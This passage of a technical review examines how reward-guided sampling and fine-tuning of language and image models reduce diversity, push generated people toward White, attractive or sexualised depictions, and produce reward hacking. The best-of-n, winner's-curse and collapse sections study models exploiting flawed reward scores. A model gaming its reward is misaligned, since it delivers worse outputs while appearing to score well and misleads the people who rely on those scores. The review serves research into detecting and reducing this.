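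The defence therefore holds best for weak guidance, around w = 0.1 to 0.3 on ImageNet, and much less well at the scales that text-to-image generators use. It is incomplete even near the class boundaries, because p(c|x) is low both for a botched malamute and for a real one that looks like a husky. Scores for whole sets of pictures cannot separate these two cases. A direct test would generate pictures from the same starting noises with and without guidance, and have people judge whether the unguided version of each picture that changed was broken or only unusual.

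## Choosing among candidates by reward: best-of-n and Feynman–Kac steering

Best-of-n only picks the highest-scoring of n finished answers, whereas guidance acts on every step of generation. Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for RLHF because it is so simple. Even with n as small as 4, it can nearly eliminate a kind of answer. More elaborate methods apply the same selection during generation, to single words or half-finished pictures. Some of these can also lose variety because the outputs they return are partly copies of one another.

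### How best-of-n changes the mix of answers

Rank every answer the model might give by its score, so that u = 0 is the lowest rank and u = 1 the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers falls at or below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·u^(n−1). On average it sits at rank n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for n = 4 and 0.94 for n = 16. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-n in this form. The KL divergence from the reference model then takes one line, since the average of ln u under this density is −1/n:

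KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 nats at n = 16 (nats are the units of natural logarithms). The formula is exact if no two answers tie in reward, and otherwise an upper bound.

A model can lose diversity even when its KL divergence from the old model is small. Suppose it stopped giving a kind of answer that used to make up 10% of its output and kept everything else in proportion. The divergence would be only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, because it averages over the answers the model still gives.

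What best-of-n does to that 10% depends on how its scores compare with the rest:

| n | KL bound (nats) | Always scores lowest | Scores spread over the lower half | Scores like the others | Always scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 10% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | practically 0 | 0.0003% | 10% | 81% |

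If a kind of answer that makes up 10% of the model's samples always scores lowest, best-of-n selects it only when all n draws are of that kind, which has probability 0.1ⁿ. If it always scores highest, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the draws, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. No answer can become more than n times as common as it was, because it must be among the n draws to be selected, but there is no matching limit on how rare an answer can become.

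As n grows, the choice among kinds of answer comes to depend only on how common each kind is among the very highest scores. A kind with a low average score but a wide spread can therefore be selected more often, if enough of its answers score that high.

Best-of-n also ignores how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Best-of-4 returns A 97.4% of the time, B 2.6% and C 0.01%, which puts it between the tilted distributions at λ = 10 and λ = 50. If B's reward were 0.999, the tilt at λ = 10 would leave the odds of A against B almost at their original 2 to 1, but best-of-4 would still return B only 2.6% of the time. Real answers of one kind get a range of scores, so a small gap between two kinds does little harm if scores within each kind vary much more than that.

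In Singhal and colleagues' tests on text, the choice of reward affected how much diversity was lost. They had SSD-LM, a diffusion model that writes text, continue 15 prompts 20 times each, and measured the percentage of two-word sequences that were distinct. Without selection, 83% were distinct. Best-of-8 lowered this to 74% when the reward favoured text that the language model GPT-2 finds predictable, but only to 82% when the reward came from a classifier of grammatical acceptability. Text can be fluent without this loss of diversity, since text written by GPT-2 Medium was about as predictable as the best-of-4 output, yet 89% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 77% for best-of-4.

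### Adding the reward to every token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a developer can also apply the reward at each token. ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the most likely next tokens, attaches each in turn to the text so far, and has a reward model score the result. It then ranks the candidates by

score(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text so far, v)

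where LM(v) is the language model's own score for token v and w is the weight of the reward. One version takes the top candidate and another samples among them. If LM(v) is a log-probability, sampling in proportion to the exponential of the score gives p_ref(v) · exp(w · r), which is the tilted distribution for a single token with w as the reward strength.

The complete answer does not follow the tilted distribution, for much the same reason that classifier-free guidance does not sample from its target distribution. The reward of an unfinished text differs from the rewards of the answers it could become. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the exact calculation would sum over every possible continuation, and that their number grows exponentially with length.

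The published diversity scores for ARGS show no loss, but they could hardly have detected one. The score falls when a single answer repeats its own word sequences, so it doesn't measure how much answers to the same prompt differ. The main comparison is also with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token and therefore gives the same answer to a prompt every time. A proper test would sample many answers to one prompt at several values of w and count how many different kinds of answer appear.

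### Selecting half-finished pictures

Best-of-n uses as much computation on bad candidates as on good ones. Feynman–Kac (FK) steering drops the bad ones early. Singhal and colleagues developed it for diffusion models from methods that statisticians use to simulate rare events.

The sampler starts k pictures from separate noise samples. At a few steps it predicts the finished picture from each partly denoised one, and the reward model scores the prediction. Each picture gets a weight, called its potential, that grows with its score. The sampler draws k pictures from the current k, with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so it may draw a high-scoring picture two or three times and a low-scoring one not at all. Denoising continues from the drawn pictures, with fresh random noise for each, until the next selection. At the end the user can keep all k pictures or only the best.

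The potentials along each path must multiply to exp(λ · r(x)), where x is the finished picture. The outputs then approach the tilted distribution as the number of pictures, k, grows, but the approximation is rough with the handful that people use in practice.

In their main image tests, Singhal and colleagues used the preference model ImageReward as the reward, with k = 4 and λ = 10, and evaluated the results on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.510 with one picture per prompt, 0.617 with best-of-4 and 0.629 with FK steering. Across four generators, FK steering beat best-of-4 by 0.003 to 0.022, so most of the improvement comes from having four candidates. The reference model already used classifier-free guidance at ω = 7.5, so any variety that guidance removed was lost before selection began.

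FK steering has a larger advantage over best-of-n when the reward favours something rare. In a test meant to help developers find dangerous behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered the text diffusion model MDLM toward toxic language. A classifier not used in the steering labelled 1.9% of the ordinary output toxic, compared with 10.8% for best-of-8 and 51.7% for FK steering with eight samples. Best-of-8 can make an output at most eight times as common, but FK steering can exceed that limit because it selects repeatedly during generation. The percentage of distinct two-word sequences fell only slightly, from 91% to 89%.

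### Why the survivors resemble one another

Each time the sampler copies one picture and drops another, the run permanently loses a starting noise. After several selections, the remaining pictures may all descend from one or two of the original noises.

This happens even when all the pictures have the same reward. With k = 4 and equal weights, any two pictures drawn in a selection have a one-in-four chance of being copies of the same parent. After four selections, the chance that two survivors share an ancestor is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. Biologists call this effect genetic drift. It is weaker in larger populations, and with k = 16 the chance falls to 23%. Differences in score speed it up. ImageReward scores lie between −2 and 2, and at λ = 10 a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring picture 148 times the weight of the other, so the lower-scoring picture is unlikely to survive even one selection.

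The extreme case is SVDD, which Singhal and colleagues describe as keeping a single candidate at each step and making k copies of it, so that all the copies have the same parent.

Images copied from the same partly denoised image look more alike the later they were copied. Early copies still have most of the denoising ahead of them and can develop different layouts, while late copies differ only in detail. The copies diverge only because the sampler adds fresh noise, and without that noise they would stay identical.

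The purely random part of the loss is avoidable. Minot, Friedensohn and Weber (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design*, spaced the draws evenly, which copies every candidate exactly once if the weights are equal. In one version of their method, they also selected only when the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², was at most half the number of candidates, k. Here wᵢ is candidate i's share of the total weight, and the effective sample size ranges from 1, when one candidate has all the weight, to k, when the weights are equal. In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues describe the opposite rule, which skips selection when the effective sample size is low. That is probably a slip, since the sampler would then select when the weights are closest to equal and there is least reason to prefer one candidate over another.

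### Reward strength and timing

To measure the cost in diversity, Singhal and colleagues took the four pictures from each run, computed embeddings with CLIP (a network that represents images and text in a common space), and averaged the squared distance between pairs. GenEval scores here are averages over all four pictures:

| Generator | Diversity, unsteered | Diversity, λ = 2 | Diversity, λ = 10 | GenEval, unsteered | GenEval, λ = 2 | GenEval, λ = 10 |
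|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.316 | 0.224 | 0.105 | 0.441 | 0.491 | 0.526 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.312 | 0.225 | 0.104 | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.522 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.295 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.510 | 0.559 | 0.578 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.286 | 0.211 | 0.106 | 0.557 | 0.586 | 0.603 |

At λ = 10, every generator loses about two thirds of its diversity. Stopping at λ = 2 gives 59% to 85% of the gain in prompt fidelity seen at λ = 10, with roughly 40% of the diversity loss. The first increases in λ therefore lose less diversity per unit of fidelity gained than later ones, as expected from the table of tilted distributions in the first section.

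The runs in the table used 100 steps, with selection every 20. Singhal and colleagues also tried doing all intermediate selection within the first 30 steps, which gives copies longer to diverge. At λ = 10, this increased diversity on all four generators (from 0.105 to 0.144 on Stable Diffusion 1.4) but usually lowered prompt fidelity. At λ = 2, it helped the two oldest generators and hurt the two newest, so early selection isn't a reliable fix.

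Early selection also relies on early scores, which are the least accurate. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering* (Hartman, Wallin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to RFdiffusion, a diffusion model for proteins. The team designed proteins to bind streptolysin O, a bacterial toxin, and measured diversity as the average share of positions where two sequences differ. Starting selection after the noisiest phase gave higher final rewards, probably because unreliable early scores can make the run settle too soon. Selecting less often preserved diversity but weakened control.

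Hartman and colleagues' reward was random because a second model had to propose an amino-acid sequence for each protein shape before the shape could be scored. When they averaged several scores for each candidate, the final reward rose and diversity stayed about the same. Part of the apparent trade-off between reward and diversity may therefore come from selecting on noise. It is less clear whether using more candidates helps, because they report that it raised diversity in the text but lowered it in a figure caption.

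### Which potential costs more diversity

The potentials must multiply to exp(λ · r(x)), and several formulas satisfy this rule. The difference potential weights a picture by how much its predicted score has risen since the last selection. The max potential uses the highest score the picture has reached so far, and the sum potential adds up all its scores. The max and sum potentials count the same good score again at every selection, so the potential at the final step divides out the excess.

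Suppose two pictures have constant predicted scores of 1.0 and 0.5, with four intermediate selections and λ = 2. Under the difference potential, the first selection favours the higher-scoring picture by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7 to 1, and later selections weight the two equally because neither score rises. Under the max potential, all four selections favour it by 2.7 to 1, which compounds to about 55 to 1. The final correction would cancel the excess, but it cannot bring back a picture the sampler has already dropped.

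Consistent with this arithmetic, Singhal and colleagues report that the max potential can leave less diversity than the difference potential at the same λ and the same number of pictures. The max potential also gave better prompt fidelity, averaging 0.616 against 0.578 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their evidence on diversity is limited to pictures for one prompt, a green stop sign in a red field. Hartman and colleagues independently found a similar pattern in proteins, where the sum potential, the max potential and one that uses only the current score all reduced sequence diversity quickly, while the difference potential kept it steadier.

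Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) get this comparison backwards in *iADD*. They used FK steering while training an image generator and chose the max potential because, they wrote, earlier work had found it better at preserving diversity. They credit this finding to the group behind the FK steering paper but cite a different title. The published FK steering paper reports the opposite, which the protein results and the arithmetic both support.

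Neupane and colleagues found that the two potentials performed similarly, possibly because of the small scale of the reward. Their reward was the CLIP score, which averaged about 0.33 for their untrained generator. If they used this score unscaled in the formula, a gap of 0.05 between two pictures at λ = 2 would favour the better one by only 1.1 to 1, and the choice of potential would hardly matter with such weak selection.

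### One run or several

Copying reduces variety only within a run, as Minot and colleagues show with nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can serve as drugs. They steered a generator called BoltzGen with 16 candidates per run, using one protein-structure predictor for the reward and another to check the finished designs. For the cancer target PD-L1, the share of designs that passed the check rose from 14.9% to 42.7%. The loops that bind the target had similar shapes within a run but differed between runs that started from different noise. Minot and colleagues conclude that steering need not reduce diversity overall. They base this on plots of the distances between passing designs and don't count distinct shapes.

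The explanation fits the account of shared ancestors. If three shapes are equally good, a run with few candidates may end with only one of them. Chance determines which one, so ten runs will probably find all three. The remedy is to divide the computation among several independent runs and keep one or two outputs from each.

More runs do not raise the share of a kind of output that the reward model scores lower, because the tilt reduces that share in every run. The diversity scores for images compare the four pictures within a run, so they combine the effect of the tilt with the effect of copying. Taking the best picture from each of several runs would therefore give more variety than those scores imply. How much more is unknown, though it is the most important figure for a service that shows each user one picture.

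### When a higher score stops meaning a better output

Selecting hard can reduce quality as well as variety. A reward model only estimates quality, and a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include an answer it overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality of the selected output changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem guarantees a rise followed by a fall only when higher scores go with better quality at the bottom of the scale and with worse quality at the very top, although they call reward hacking inevitable.

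The reason for the single turn lies in the density n·u^(n−1). Raising n slightly takes probability from all ranks below some point and gives it to all ranks above it, and that point moves upward as n grows. Suppose that true quality at rank u is u − 0.5·u¹⁹. It rises with the score up to about the 88th percentile and then drops, so that the top-scoring answer is no better than the median one. The average quality under best-of-n is then

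n/(n + 1) − 0.5·n/(n + 19)

which is 0.475 at n = 1, peaks at 0.741 at n = 8, and falls to 0.599 at n = 64. Over the same range the KL bound keeps growing, from 0 to 1.20 and then 3.17 nats. Beyond n = 8 the developer pays for more computation and gets answers that are both worse and further from the original mix.

HedgeTune finds the peak in true quality. It needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger reward model that takes more compute to run, and uses them once to choose the setting. For soft best-of-n, the randomised version of best-of-n, HedgeTune raises λ until higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the answers that would be returned. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Tuned soft best-of-n still gave 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50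 onward.

Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection by the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best n and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with selection by the reward model alone, but held at 22.1% with selection by familiarity alone.

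Reward hacking can also concentrate outputs on a bad mode. Minot and colleagues let candidates built on six nanobody frameworks compete in one run. 53% of them ended up on a single framework because the reward predictor scored it highly, but none of the designs on that framework passed a separate predictor used as a check. A slower procedure that ranked the frameworks by this second predictor reduced the problem.

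The main results for HedgeTune and for the penalty on unusual answers cover quality and accuracy, not diversity, which the two methods probably affect differently. HedgeTune often selects a smaller n or λ, which keeps the mix of answers closer to the reference model's. The penalty lowers the score of answers that seem atypical according to a network trained on the model's own samples. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, this mostly removes mistakes. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. When a question has several good answers, the penalty could lower an uncommon one's score just for being uncommon, on top of any disadvantage it already has in the reward.

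## Race and gender in images optimised for a preference score

Optimising images for a reward can change who appears in them as well as how much they differ from one another. If a photo of a White doctor gets a slightly higher preference score than a similar photo of a Black doctor, steering toward that score may turn the Black doctor into a White one, even though the prompt doesn't mention race. Most of the evidence comes from ReNO, Eyring and colleagues' method, which adjusts the image generator's starting noise and leaves the generator itself unchanged.

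### Climbing the reward through the starting noise

ReNO uses one-step generators because the reward's gradient then passes through the network only once. Over many denoising steps it tends to explode or vanish. Each round changes the noise ε to

ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …]

where x is the picture that the current noise produces, the r's are reward models with weights w, and η sets the step size. Eyring and colleagues combine ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score, so that a flaw in any one of them has less influence. They cap the size of the gradient and keep the highest-scoring picture from the whole climb. Fifty rounds raised the small generator SD-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.62 on GenEval, the test of prompt fidelity.

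With d standing for the number of values in the noise, the term that keeps its length typical is

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

K does not constrain the direction of the noise. Noise that gives a Black doctor can be as long as noise that gives a White doctor, so K does nothing to keep a picture in its original group. ReNO moves every picture toward a higher score, so even a small difference in score can push many pictures in the same direction if it is consistent. Sampling from the tilted distribution, which ReNO does not do, would roughly keep the proportions of groups with similar scores at moderate λ.

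### Finding noise that yields a given group

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ReNO with one reward at a time on three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. The rewards included the preference models HPS, ImageReward and PickScore, the CLIP score, and an aesthetic score that rates a picture without using the prompt. The prompts for the race tests named an occupation and a setting but no demographic group, as in "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital".

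Image generators seldom produce a balanced mix from prompts like these. In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine industrial generators and found that most failed the four-fifths rule, which limits the gap between groups. Random sampling would have taken too long to produce enough images of Black or Asian doctors, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for noise that produces them.

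The searches covered 120 combinations of four races, two genders and 15 occupations. For each combination, a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, drew three reference pictures from an explicit prompt. The search then adjusted the noise for 200 rounds to make the picture for a prompt such as "a female doctor" resemble the references in CLIP's embedding space. It ran for another 200 rounds with the gender removed from the prompt. Some searches failed, so the groups started with unequal numbers.

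The generated pictures were labelled using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. Averaging the portraits' CLIP embeddings within each of eight groups gave one anchor per group, and each generated picture received the label of its nearest anchor. The labels reflect how CLIP represents appearance, since generated people have no self-reported race or gender.

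### Convergence on White faces

After 100 rounds of optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that had started as non-White counted as White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, averaged over the generators. White pictures overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimising with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men, and optimising with CLIP turned more than 26%.

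If those rates held for ordinary starting noise, a generator that drew 80% White and 20% non-White people would draw about 2% non-White people after optimisation with HPS. The effective number of these two groups would fall from 1.65 to 1.11.

The reward must account for much of the shift toward White faces. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the optimisation in reverse, lowering the reward, non-White pictures mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more pictures of other groups became Black. The noise came from a long search, so it may be fragile, and perhaps any disturbance sends the picture back to the White doctor that the generator usually draws. But fragile noise alone would have produced White faces whether the reward was raised or lowered.

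Abdel Magid and colleagues' other control, Incompression, is less helpful. It scores only the fine detail in a picture and isn't trained on any data, so it contains no learned human preferences. However, they describe it in the main text as maximising high-frequency detail, while their formula in the appendix rewards the absence of such detail. They also leave it out of their discussion of the race results.

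### Sexualised pictures of women

In a separate experiment, the prompts named a gender, and often a race and an everyday activity such as eating a banana or riding a bike. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over the generators. A picture counts as sexualised if a classifier puts it in any class other than "neutral", so the rate includes mild cases classed as "low". Abdel Magid and colleagues write the increases as percentages, but they calculate them by subtracting the rate before optimisation from the rate after it. A starting rate of 5% would therefore rise to 24% for women and 12% for men.

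A second measure, bare skin on the body as a share of the visible person, doesn't depend on that classifier's definition of unsafe. Optimising for PickScore increased this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men. These images already matched their prompts in gender and activity, so the changes had little to do with following the prompt better.

### How the scores rank matched pictures

The optimisation results suggest that the scores themselves differ by group, and Abdel Magid and colleagues checked this without generating anything new. They took three collections of matched pictures, in which the people differ mainly in race or gender, and scored every picture in a set against the same text. For each prompt they then fitted

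score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest across collections and prompts, whereas a score that measured only image quality should give coefficients near zero. The order held even for prompts such as "dishonest", so the preference for White faces doesn't come from associating them with flattering words. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows the text, ranked White people first for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones.

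On a collection of plain faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps in score named occupations. Men's faces scored higher for jobs held mostly by men in US employment statistics, and women's faces scored higher for jobs held mostly by women, although men also outscored women in a good number of majority-female jobs. Women did not outscore men in majority-male jobs. The gaps were smaller for pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these pictures contained other evidence of the occupation.

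The human comparisons behind these scores are one likely source of the bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in preference datasets before examining the reward models trained on them. Preference data cannot be the only source, because CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, shifted over a third of non-White pictures.

### A shift in one direction while general variety rises

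Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO made pictures from the same prompt more varied. They used 50 starting noises for each of 110 prompts and used DINO, an image-embedding network, to measure the average similarity between pictures. Similarity fell from 0.770 to 0.712 for SD-Turbo and from 0.835 to 0.763 for SDXL-Turbo, and a second measure also showed more variety. They suggest that optimisation gives the noise more structure and moves it away from the average.

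Diversity, as measured by a general similarity score, can rise even as images converge on White faces and a whole group disappears. A hundred pictures of White doctors can differ more in pose, lighting and background than a hundred pictures of doctors of several races who all stand in front of the same wall. No single experiment here shows both effects, though, because Eyring and colleagues combined four rewards on general prompts, while the race tests used one reward and occupation prompts.

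Extra independent runs can recover modes lost by chance, but they won't restore images of Black doctors if the reward pushes nearly every starting point toward a White doctor.

### Weak points in the evidence

The experiment relies too heavily on CLIP. One version guided the search for starting noise, a related version labelled the results, and HPS is itself a fine-tuned CLIP. CLIP may therefore rate a starting picture as more like a Black woman than a person would, and some of the later "conversions" may only reverse that overestimate. Glossier lighting could also move a picture's embedding toward the White anchor without much change in the face.

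CLIP-based race labels can be inaccurate. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested a different CLIP classifier that used text descriptions as anchors. It labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. That error would bias results against the finding, because it would hide convergence on White faces. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone instead but found it too sensitive to lighting, which was also a problem in the INFELM tests. Human labels for a sample of before-and-after pairs would be stronger evidence than labels from another automatic classifier.

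The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reward strength, because each reward had one fixed weight and only its sign varied. The lower figure for CLIP may partly reflect a weaker push, and the results can't show whether a gentle push would have left most faces unchanged. The runs also lasted 100 rounds, twice as long as in the main ReNO experiments, and lacked the protection of combining several rewards. Combining them might not have helped much here, because HPS, ImageReward and CLIP all pushed toward White faces.

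The shift towards White faces also appeared with a different optimisation method. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) trained a small face generator directly on PickScore and compared faces generated from the same starting noise before and after training. According to FairFace, a face classifier that doesn't rely on CLIP anchors, non-White faces commonly became White. The shift is therefore probably real, but the 89.2% figure is best read as the result of strong optimisation from unusual starting points.

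### The pull toward attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues traced a related bias from human judgements to generated pictures. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive (p = 0.0018), even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

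The team then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard that ranks image generators by users' votes between two pictures. When the generated faces were more attractive, they led the real photographs by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12. The average attractiveness gap was 33.8 points in the first case and 9.8 in the second, so the two leads aren't directly comparable. The simulation shows that attractiveness can skew such a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure how far any existing one is off.

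Preference models tend to give attractive faces higher scores. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of 100 faces, one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five models, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger ones. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge fidelity, fit with the prompt and harmlessness, which may explain the difference. An edit can change more than its intended attribute, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in real photographs, at 0.35.

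The clearest example comes from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α generated faces that an attractiveness predictor rated 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of ReNO with the reward model HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and is supposed to reward images that match it, so here its preference for attractive faces outweighed the user's request.

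In a smaller run of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Abdel Magid and colleagues, by contrast, saw large numbers of women become men under ImageReward. The two studies used different prompts as well as different rewards. A plain request for a face leaves room for the reward to favour young women, while a request for a pilot or a politician brings in the scores' biases about who does that job. FairFace labelled all 300 faces White before and after optimisation, so there was no racial variety to lose.

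As a remedy, Mannering and colleagues adjust the score after the fact. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness, the new score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

The coefficients β₀ and β₁ are chosen to keep the adjusted score Ŝ close to the original score S while making it carry as little information as possible about attractiveness, A. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. That test covers only finished pictures, and a generator optimised against Ŝ could still learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor, which agrees with human labels on only 81% of faces.

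### Rewarding a set of pictures for covering groups

Correcting a score removes a push toward one group, but it doesn't bring in groups that the generator rarely draws. No single picture can represent every group, so Onoda and colleagues score pictures in sets. Their method, MultiMaxPO, gives each picture x a score r_d(x) for each group d, takes the best score in a set of k pictures for each group, and adds up these maxima:

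G = Σ_d max(r_d(x₁), …, r_d(x_k))

A second picture of a group that the set already covers adds almost nothing, while the first picture of a missing group adds a lot. If every picture belongs to exactly one group and group d has probability q_d, the expected total is

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

The gain from making a group with share q_d slightly more common is k(1 − q_d)^(k−1). At k = 5, that is 4.6 for a group with a 2% share and 0.13 for a group with a 60% share, so training pushes hardest to increase the rarest group's share. Without other constraints, the best solution is equal shares. At k = 1, the expected total is always 1, so the reward has no effect on the mix.

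Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on neutral prompts for portraits and tested it on 200 occupations, with five categories of perceived race. Their Fairness Score is 1 when all categories are equally common across the pooled pictures and 0 when only one appears:

| Method | Fairness Score, FairFace | Fairness Score, vision-language model | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
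| Original generator | 0.494 | 0.286 | 0.222 |
| Training, each picture scored alone | 0.521 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| Training, bonus for less common labels | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance (no training) | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.156 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.644 | 0.225 |

Weak Guidance comes close to MultiMaxPO in demographic balance but loses much of the match with the prompt, which MultiMaxPO largely keeps. The training reward came from the CLIP classifier that mislabels many White faces, but training used neither evaluator in the table, so the gain doesn't come only from exploiting CLIP's errors. The gain was smaller on FLUX.1-dev, from 0.387 to 0.581 by FairFace's labels.

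Diversity within a single prompt improved much less than the Fairness Score suggests. Among batches of 16 pictures of one occupation, 19% included all five categories, compared with 9% for the original generator and 86% for a generator with equal shares. The Fairness Score pools all 200 occupations, so it can look good even if one occupation leans toward one group and the next toward another. One category may also have remained rare across all occupations.

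MultiMaxPO needs a list of groups and a usable score for each, and it can only increase the frequency of groups that the generator already draws at least occasionally. These five categories don't measure Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people, so the reward does nothing to preserve how often they appear.

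## Training image generators on a single preference score

ReNO searches for better starting noise each time it makes a picture. Training the generator itself on the reward instead takes longer at first but adds little or no time to each later picture. The trained generator may draw almost the same picture whenever someone repeats a prompt, or give every portrait the same face. Some researchers attribute this to the goal of maximising a score, and others to flaws in the scores.

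### Two ways to train on a reward

If the reward is differentiable, its gradient can pass backward through the sampling steps to the generator's parameters. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) call this method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. The generator makes a picture, the reward model scores it, and the gradient is used to calculate how each parameter should change to raise the score. Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only small extra matrices, called LoRA weights, which the generator adds to them.

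A variant called DRaFT-K computes the gradient through only the last K of the 50 sampling steps, to keep it from exploding. Setting K = 1 gave the best reward for the computation used. But the network uses the same weights at every step, so training on the last step also changes the early steps, which determine the mode.

Clark and colleagues trained image generators to raise a score for aesthetic quality, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. DRaFT learned over 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The pictures improved at first, but eventually all the methods they tested produced very similar high-scoring images.

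Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, take the other route, reinforcement learning, which needs only the score and not its gradient. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the procedure. For each prompt the current generator makes a group of pictures, and each picture gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

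Training raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to pictures with above-average scores, lowers it for steps that led to below-average scores, and limits the size of each update. The usual samplers for these generators add no fresh noise, which leaves few paths to compare. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at every step, using a method that in theory leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged.

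Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small gaps in reward count as much as large ones. In a group of two, pictures that score 0.2 and 0.9 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do pictures that score 0.80 and 0.81. The effective reward strength is roughly 1/(βσ), where β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model and σ is the standard deviation, so it rises as the scores in a group converge.

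### Why unpenalised training ends in one picture

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that maximising expected reward without a penalty leads to a single picture per prompt. Their proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, but the basic idea is that expected reward is an average, which equals the highest possible score only if every generated picture has that score. If only one possible picture has it, the optimal generator draws that picture every time.

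The proof holds for any reward and any training method, and it explains why one attempted remedy failed. Clark and colleagues switched off a random part of the reward model, sometimes over 95% of it, each time it scored a picture, but the outputs still converged. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over these random choices gives another fixed reward, with its own best picture.

The lemma assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that training reaches the optimum, and that one picture scores higher than all the others. If several pictures tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. The proof does not cover the case where a whole region of pictures ties.

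Jena and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, but their lemma proves only that the generator collapses. *GARDO* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is hackable if maximising it can make the generator score worse than the reference model on the true reward. A generator that always drew the best possible picture would have collapsed without any hacking.

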